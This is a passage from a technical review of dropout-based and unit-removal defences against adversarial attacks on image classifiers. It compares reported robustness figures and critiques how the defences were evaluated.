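where q is an estimate of how probable the patch is, based on its similarity to neighbouring patches. They then draw the units to remove with probabilities proportional to exp(−I/T), where T is a parameter called the temperature. A patch of plain sky looks like its neighbours, so I is low and the program often drops the units that respond to it. The edge of a wing stands out more, so its units usually stay. As T grows, the differences disappear and the method becomes ordinary random dropout. After the main training, Shi and colleagues fine-tune the network without dropout so that it can run whole at test time.

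They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, using PGD both to train and to attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 1/255 (%) | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 8/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.57 | 55.26 | 7.99 | 0.01 |
| Informative dropout | 94.08 | 59.35 | 12.41 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 86.62 | 82.03 | 77.44 | 42.05 |
| Adversarial training with informative dropout | 86.50 | 82.06 | 77.41 | 43.19 |

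On its own, informative dropout added about four points under the two weakest attacks and nothing useful at 8/255. When combined with adversarial training, it made no difference at the small budgets and added 1.14 points at 8/255. That gain is too small to be sure of, because the table doesn't show variation between runs, and Vivek and Babu's results at the same budget varied by about as much over three runs of their method.

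The experiment also didn't test ordinary random dropout, so it can't show that choosing units by image content matters for attacks. Shi and colleagues made that comparison on another task, recognising new classes from a single example each. Ordinary dropout scored 35.54%, hardly better than the 35.24% without dropout, while choosing units by content scored 37.89% at the best temperature.

*Informative Dropout* removes hidden units, whereas *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains networks on images with a random share of their pixels missing, anywhere from none to all. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs under L2, L∞ and L0 attacks (L0 attacks limit how many pixels can change), with a small loss of clean accuracy. This is the main evidence that random removal alone can help, but it doesn't directly contradict the failures of random dropout, because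 removing most of an image's pixels changes what the network can learn from it, while dropping hidden units leaves the image intact. Reported gains also depend heavily on the size of the attack. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a gain of four points at 2/255 had vanished by 8/255.

### Worst-case masks under input attacks

Park and colleagues compared adversarial dropout with training methods that perturb the input, first on images and then in a later paper on recurrent networks. They trained networks with each method and with combinations of them, but compared the networks on unmodified test data. Neither paper's main text reports accuracy on adversarial examples.

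No later study appears to have tested adversarial dropout under strong input attacks, with or without adversarial training, though a small test within a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. The closest evidence comes from Suri and Evans's penalty on sensitive units, which seemed to give robustness under PGD, but that robustness didn't hold up against their 16-unit attack.

Adversarial dropout could produce the same kind of false result. It increased the number of zero activations in Park and colleagues' autoencoder. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that ReLU networks do better under gradient attacks because inactive units block the gradient, which they call a form of gradient masking. If so, a network with sparser activations might score well under PGD because the attack gets less gradient information, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

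There are also reasons to expect little protection. On MNIST, the worst-case masks were almost entirely random, and the search ignores silent units that an attacker can switch on. Combining the masks with VAT lowered clean error on CIFAR-10, which is more hopeful, but it is unknown whether the combination also helps under attack.

### An experiment to settle it

A useful test would train one network design on CIFAR-10 in four ways: without dropout, with random dropout, with a penalty for flipping randomly chosen mask entries, and with the same penalty for flips chosen by the search. The last two would share base masks, flip budget and penalty weight, and differ only in how the program chooses the flips. The experimenters would then repeat all four with PGD adversarial training.

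In the second set, PGD should use the same dropout mask for every step of an attack, as *FreeLB* recommends, because otherwise each step attacks a different network. The search for worst-case masks should run on both the clean and the perturbed image, to find units that are active only under attack.

A preliminary check should confirm that training with worst-case masks makes a network better at withstanding the loss of units, using a different search for masks from the one used in training. If the network fails this check, its accuracy under input attacks can't show whether resistance to losing units carries over to resistance to input attacks.

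The input attacks need to be strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested seven published defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Changing only the step size from a quarter of ε to twice ε raised measured accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Shi and colleagues' gain of 1.14 points is within this range, so a gain of that size could come from a badly tuned attack. Auto-PGD gave the lowest accuracy for all seven defences. The test should also include an attack that uses no gradients, to detect gradient masking.

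Among these seven defences, a network that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019 had the highest accuracy under Auto-PGD, 61.47%, and a clean accuracy of 89.69%. The 61.47% is too old to be a benchmark for the best defences of 2026, but the results with scheduled dropout (45.66%) and informative dropout (43.19%) were well below it, even though both came from weaker attacks. An improvement on a weak baseline might disappear on a better one, so the experiment should use a defence that is competitive when it is run.

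It would also need many repetitions. If robust accuracy varied between runs as much as it did for Vivek and Babu, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 25 networks per method. At the speed of their single graphics card, training one network with PGD takes about 23 hours, so the 100 networks in the second set would take more than three months. Newer hardware is faster, though, and the runs could go in parallel.

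If flips found by search gave higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than random flips, including under the gradient-free attack, that would be direct evidence that training against the removal of hidden units also protects against altered inputs. If both kinds helped equally, the benefit would come from the consistency penalty, and searching for the worst mask would be unnecessary for this purpose.

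## Removing units when the network is used

Some defences remove units when the network makes predictions, not just during training. Some of them draw a new random mask for each prediction, so an attacker can't know which units will be present. Others delete units permanently before training. Both approaches have done well against some attacks, but the best-tested examples of each do much worse when the attacker takes the removal into account.

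### Dropout at every prediction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, keep dropout switched on when the network classifies images. They describe this as a game in which the attacker and the defender know each other's strategies. The defender chooses the test-time dropout rate. The attacker knows the weights and the dropout rates but not the mask the network will draw for its next prediction.

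1. Train the network with a dropout rate between 0.3 and 0.7, whichever gives the best clean accuracy.
2. Start with a test-time rate of zero.
3. Raise the rate by one step, attack the network at the new rate, and measure both its clean accuracy and the attack's success.
4. Repeat step 3 until clean accuracy has fallen by the largest amount the defender will accept.

The defender uses only clean accuracy to decide when to stop, and so would pick the same rate against any attacker. The procedure therefore doesn't really solve a game. It can also stop one step too late, at a rate that lowers accuracy by more than the defender allowed.

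In the experiments, dropout acted on one fully connected layer, which had 200 units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. Each attack was targeted, meaning it was designed to make the network assign an image to a particular wrong class. The JSMA attack changes a small number of influential pixels.

| Dataset and attack | Success without the defence (%) | Success with it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 13.89 |
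| MNIST, JSMA | 91.89 | 26.78 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 40.67 | 16.44 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 43.33 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 32.48 | 13.89 |

The cost was less than one point of clean accuracy on MNIST and about three points on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network reached 80%.

These success rates are hard to translate into robust accuracy. If a targeted attack is meant to make the network label a cat as a frog, and the network labels it as a truck, the attack counts as a failure although the network is wrong. The FGSM attack could move every colour value by a quarter of its full range. A network reduced to random guessing would still pick the target only about 10% of the time, so a success rate of 13.89% is compatible with very low robust accuracy. Test-time dropout also lowered the success rate only slightly, since training with dropout and then running the whole network had already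 reduced it to 15.87% for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack have a different problem. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a new mask may shift the boundary enough to make the adversarial example fail. A fair test would raise the attack's confidence setting, which makes it go further past the boundary.

Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to the variance of the gradients. They computed 50 gradients for the same image under different masks and found that the gradients varied more as the test-time dropout rate rose. A single gradient may therefore give an attacker mostly noise.

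### Keeping the most active units

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon and colleagues proposed, also draws a new mask for every prediction, but it is more likely to keep units with large activations. It does the following in each layer:

1. Give unit i the probability pᵢ = |hᵢ| / Σₖ |hₖ|, its share of the layer's total activation.
2. Draw r times from the layer with these probabilities, allowing the same unit to come up more than once.
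3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide the activation of each surviving unit by its chance of surviving:

hᵢ / (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^r)

The division keeps each unit's expected activation equal to its original value. The method can therefore work on a trained network without further training. Ordinary dropout usually harms such a network more, because it is just as likely to remove the important units as the others.

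If four units have activations 0.8, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and r is 4, their chances of surviving are 67%, 12%, 98% and 40%, and the survivors' activations become 1.19, 0.86, 2.05 and 0.99. The weakest unit usually disappears, but when it survives, its activation is more than eight times as large as before. When r equals the number of units, a weak unit that survives ends up near the layer's average activation. A unit with zero activation never survives, but an attacker who activates it gives it a chance of being drawn.

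Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with r equal to the number of units in each layer. The table shows accuracy under an attack that takes repeated FGSM steps. To attack the pruned network directly, they averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step.

| Largest change per colour value (0–255 scale) | Whole network (%) | SAP, attacked directly (%) | SAP, with images made to fool the whole network (%) |
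| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

SAP lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points. Its gain under direct attack seems many times larger, but that attack was weak. In the last column, images made for the network without pruning did far more damage. An attacker who knows the weights can always use those images, so robust accuracy at a change of 4 can't be higher than 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to the pruned network's gradients, which are noisier and take much more computation.

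Adding SAP to an adversarially trained network left accuracy under single-step attacks about the same at small budgets and raised it by nearly eight points at budgets of 16 and 32. In six Atari games, SAP usually raised an attacked player's score, sometimes enormously, but without an attack it lowered the score by 4.5% to 65.8%.

### Noise in the gradient

A noisy gradient makes a network harder to attack without necessarily making it more robust. The attacker wants a perturbation r that works under most masks, and so tries to raise the average loss:

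average over m of L(θ, x + r, y, m)

The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients under the individual masks. An attacker who can run the network can estimate this gradient by drawing many masks and averaging their gradients. The noise in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

Suppose the true gradient for each pixel has size 1, and the gradient computed with one random mask has noise with a standard deviation of 5. One mask then gives the right sign for about 58% of the pixels. Averaging over 100 masks reduces the noise to 0.5 and gives the right sign for about 98%. If the loss is linear, an FGSM step based on one mask would raise the loss by about 16% as much as a step based on the true gradient. With 100 masks, the figure would be about 95% for the same network. An attack that takes many small steps also averages out some of the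 noise, even if it draws only one new mask per step.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this objection in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences that seem to work because they deprive attackers of useful gradients. To attack SAP, they averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. They also had to correct a numerical problem, because dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. SAP's accuracy then fell to 9% with an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. The smaller budget is close to a change of 4 on the 0–255 scale, for which Dhillon and colleagues had measured 76.7% accuracy.

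Dhillon and colleagues tried several other sources of randomness, including ordinary dropout at test time and random noise in the weights or activations, and none of them helped. They left open why SAP was the exception. The numerical problem may also help to explain this, because SAP's rescaling probably damaged the attacker's gradients in a way that averaging alone couldn't repair.

Dhillon and colleagues' result for ordinary dropout also conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues. Both groups used dropout in training and at test time on CIFAR-10, but the former found no added robustness and the latter reported a large effect. One important difference is how the attacks computed gradients. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 masks by default, while Wang and colleagues describe computing gradients on sampled subnetworks, as in dropout training, without averaging over masks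 for each image. The groups also used different attacks, networks and measures of success, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are what one would expect if the protection came mostly from noise.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with SAP deserves some caution too. SAP reduced the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack only to 77.78%, while defensive dropout reduced it to 43.33% at similar clean accuracy. The 43.33% and all six success rates they report for SAP are whole multiples of one ninetieth. This would fit a test of ten images with nine wrong targets each, although they don't state the number. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone even with 90 attacks, but ten images would be very few for ranking two defences.

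Randomness can help in principle when fooling the network under different masks takes different perturbations. Suppose a network chooses between two masks with equal probability, and some perturbation within the budget fools it under each mask, but none fools it under both. An attacker who knows the mask always succeeds, while one who has to guess succeeds only half the time. If some perturbation fools the network under both masks, choosing the mask at random doesn't help. Dropout training makes such a perturbation more likely to exist, because it makes the network behave similarly under different masks.

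Even when randomness lowers the success rate, it may only delay an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 13.89% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 53% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because some images may be vulnerable under nearly every mask and others under almost none.

A defender can also average the predictions over many masks, as Dhillon and colleagues did when they measured accuracy. This usually makes the predictions more accurate, but it also removes the uncertainty that the defence relies on. With enough masks, the average is nearly a fixed function of the image, and the attacker can attack it like any other classifier.

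### Dropping pixels at test time

*Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* applies the same idea to the input, removing random colour values both in training and when the network is used. The researchers argue that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network needs only a few of them. After ordinary training, a ResNet-110 classified 93.9% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly. With 90% of the values removed, a network trained at that removal rate reached 81.1%, and one trained at rates chosen at random between 0 and 100% reached 83.0%. With the second network, the defender can also choose the rate after training, trading clean accuracy for robustness.

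The attack in this study was better suited to a random defence than the one Wang and colleagues used. It was a PGD attack that averaged the gradient over ten masks. The researchers ran targeted and untargeted versions with two loss functions and reported the most successful version. Higher drop rates still gave higher robust accuracy, at L∞ budgets of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 32/255 on traffic signs.

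However, ten masks are very few when each one hides 90% of the image. The attack computes the gradient only for the values that a mask keeps. All ten masks hide a given value with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so each step has no gradient for about a third of the image. New masks at later steps would fill in some of these gaps. An attack with 100 masks per step would leave almost no gaps, and the reported robustness could be considerably lower against it.

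Dropping pixels makes more obvious sense against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. If the attacker alters 3% of the image and the network receives a tenth of the pixels, only about a tenth of the altered pixels get through. Those still make up about 3% of its input, so the protection must come mainly from training on incomplete images and from the attacker not knowing which changes will survive. For these attacks, the researchers also averaged the predictions over ten masks and rejected images for which the average was too uncertain. With this check, accuracy on attacked images matched accuracy on clean ones at high drop rates.

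### Testing a random defence fairly

These experiments suggest that anyone testing a defence that removes units at random should use an attack that maximises the average loss over masks, and should increase the number of draws per step until robust accuracy stops falling. Dhillon and colleagues did part of this. More draws made their single-step attack stronger, but even with 1,000 draws, SAP was still more accurate than the whole network at budgets of 1 and 2. They limited the multi-step attack to ten draws, however, and more draws can't correct gradients that are numerically wrong.

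A test should therefore include attacks that don't use the random network's gradients, such as images made for the same network without the masks, or a search that only observes the predictions. If either causes more errors than the attack that uses those gradients, that attack needs fixing. The experimenters should then test the finished images under many new masks, because an image that fools the network under the masks used to make it may fail under others. They also need to state whether each prediction uses one mask or averages over several, since these are different classifiers.

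Such tests take a lot of computing, which helps to explain why early studies fell short. One backward pass through the SAP network took Dhillon and colleagues about 20 seconds for 512 images on eight graphics processors. At that speed, an attack with 100 steps and 100 draws per step would have taken more than two days for those images and about 45 days for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Modern hardware would be much faster, and an attacker who cares about one image doesn't need to attack the whole test set.

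### Disagreement between masks as a warning

Random masks could also help a network detect an attack rather than resist it. If the predictions for an image vary widely from mask to mask, the image may be unlike any in the training data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) tested which measure of uncertainty best reveals adversarial examples.

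The simplest measure is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high whenever the network hesitates between classes. But the network may hesitate because the image is ambiguous, which is no sign of an attack. Smith and Gal therefore prefer the mutual information:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If every mask gives a 50% chance of cat and 50% of dog, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If half the masks give a 100% chance of cat and the other half give a 100% chance of dog, the average prediction is the same, but the individual predictions have no entropy, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. The mutual information therefore measures how much the masks disagree, excluding any uncertainty they all share.

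Smith and Gal tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new classifier, and drew 20 masks per image. The table gives their results for the smaller of two attack budgets. The AUC is the chance that an adversarial image scores higher than one that is unmodified or has random noise added.

| Attack | Success without test-time dropout (%) | Success with it (%) | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
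| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 51.7 | 56.3 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Repeated FGSM steps | 75.7 | 90.0 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 74.3 | 91.7 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Mutual information was somewhat useful for detecting the multi-step attacks but hardly at all for detecting FGSM. An AUC of 0.73 is too low for reliable detection, because any threshold that catches most attacks would also flag many ordinary images.

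The AUC of 0.071 for entropy means that the network was almost always more confident about the adversarial images than about the others. Reversing the rule and treating unusual confidence as suspicious would give an AUC of 0.93, far better than mutual information. But an attacker could easily evade this rule by stopping the attack earlier, because the high confidence comes from attacks that go further than they need to.

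A deliberate attacker can also evade detection based on mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a perturbation that makes the network confidently wrong under every mask lowers both. The attacks in this experiment were designed only to change the predicted class, and an attack also designed to reduce disagreement between masks would be harder to detect.

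Smith and Gal don't claim that dropout alone is a very convincing defence, and they say that attacks on dropout networks can still succeed without visibly changing the image. They believe that dropout underestimates uncertainty. To illustrate this on MNIST, they searched for images that look like nonsense but that the network confidently classifies as digits. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of this false confidence. They also write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their table the attack changed the predicted class more often with dropout on, for all six combinations of attack and budget. Dropout also lowered this network's accuracy on clean images, so the random masks alone may have caused some of these changes.

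Training a network to predict consistently across masks may weaken the warning further. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the predictions over masks is a first approximation to the mutual information. Fraternal dropout penalises this variance, and adversarial dropout also reduces the difference between predictions under different masks. After either kind of training, a network's predictions should vary less between masks, perhaps even on adversarial images, though nobody seems to have tested this.

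### Deleting units before training

A fixed mask avoids noisy gradients because the network is the same at every prediction. Luo, Cai and colleagues describe essentially the same method in *Random Mask* (2020) and *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019). Before training, they choose random positions in each channel of the lower convolutional layers and permanently set the units there to zero. They then train the network as usual on clean images. The best results against attacks came from removing most of the units in the masked layers, often around 90%.

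Like Shi and colleagues, they want the network to rely less on texture, and they expect gaps in the lower layers to force it to use shape. Some of their evidence supports this. They took ImageNet images that both an ordinary ResNet-18 and the masked version had classified correctly, cut each image into a grid of 16 patches and shuffled the patches, which preserves texture but destroys shape. The ordinary network still recognised 84% of the images, and the masked network 57%. On images with altered textures but intact shapes, the masked network did better, at 20% against 15%.

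Most of the tests used transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial images for one network and tries them on another. The table gives the 2019 paper's CIFAR-10 results for adversarial images made for an ordinary network with a budget of 8/255. SpatialDropout and DropBlock are forms of random dropout that remove whole channels and square blocks, respectively, during training.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Transferred FGSM (%) | Transferred PGD (%) |
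| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.39 | 52.88 | 15.98 |
| With SpatialDropout | 95.98 | 51.63 | 14.28 |
| With DropBlock | 95.81 | 51.55 | 12.71 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.30 | 85.60 | 86.00 |
| With a fixed mask | 91.12 | 86.24 | 88.43 |

The fixed mask beat adversarial training in every column without using any adversarial examples. Neither kind of random dropout helped. The location of the removed units also mattered a lot. Masking the upper layers gave no protection, and removing whole channels worked much less well than removing scattered positions.

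Luo and colleagues also ran PGD directly on the masked networks, with very different results. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 and count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Units kept in the masked layers | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 2/255 (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 95.33 | 23.80 | 3.16 | 0.02 |
| Half | 93.39 | 38.16 | 6.67 | 0.12 |
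| 30% | 91.83 | 49.01 | 18.93 | 2.86 |

The masked network has almost no protection at 8/255, although results from the transferred attack had suggested that it was better protected than an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy at the same budget under an attack with twice as many steps. The mask did help against small perturbations, but the attack there used only four to ten steps, so a stronger one would probably lower these figures.

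A transferred attack relies on two networks sharing the same weaknesses. The masked network learned different features from the ordinary one, so adversarial images made for the ordinary network often failed to fool it. Luo and colleagues' other experiments show how much this depends on which network the attacker uses to make the images. With a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 that kept 30% of its units in the masked layers withstood 78% of the images made for an ordinary ResNet-18, but only 37% of those made for another masked network with a different random mask. Images made for a network with the same mask but different starting weights gave almost the same result as those made with a different mask, so an attacker only needs to know that the network has a mask, and keeping the mask secret adds no protection.

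The results for transferred attacks also differ between the two papers. Both describe a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, made for a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-18 that kept 30% of its units. The clean accuracy and the FGSM results are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that the networks were the same. Yet the network withstood 87% of the PGD images in the 2019 paper and only 48% in the 2020 paper by Luo and colleagues. Some unreported detail of the attack must have had a large effect, and the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

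Some of the gain does seem to be real. The 2019 paper includes the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predictions and gradually shrinks a large perturbation. The median squared perturbation it needed was almost five times as large for a network that kept 10% of its units as for an ordinary one, or a little more than twice as large in length. That is still a typical change of only about 1.5 per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Combining a fixed mask with adversarial training raised accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack from 50.0% to 51.6%, a small gain that could easily come from differences between training runs.

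Luo and colleagues argue that direct attacks understate their networks' robustness because the resulting images often fool people too. They suggest that a network isn't wrong to call an altered image of a frog a cat if it looks like one. They showed 13 people pairs of adversarial images, one made for a masked network and one for an ordinary network, and asked which better matched its predicted label. On average, people chose the masked network's image about 32 times out of 50. This suggests that the masked network uses features that are more meaningful to people, but it doesn't show that people would have misclassified the images. The examples displayed in the papers have budgets of at least 16/255, so they aren't evidence that people would be fooled at 8/255, where the network's accuracy was 2.86%.

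### Choosing the units to delete

Random Mask ignores what each unit does. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, instead learn which units to remove during adversarial training. They define the vulnerability of a unit as the average distance between its activation on a clean image and on the adversarial version:

vulnerability of unit i = average over x of |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x + r)|

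Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on adversarial images plus a penalty on the network's average vulnerability. At the same time, it learns a mask that lowers the loss on adversarial images, so that the network can discard units whose activations an attack distorts badly. Madaan and colleagues reported better accuracy than earlier methods on both clean and adversarial images, using a fraction of the full network's weights.

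The vulnerability measure records how far an attack moves a unit's activation but not how much the output depends on that activation. It also changes with the unit's scale, so a ReLU network could lower the penalty partly by shrinking its activations and enlarging the outgoing weights to match. The mask is less prone to this problem because it is set using the loss on adversarial images, which depends on the network's output. Since the method includes adversarial training, the benefit of removing units is only whatever accuracy it adds beyond the same training without a mask.
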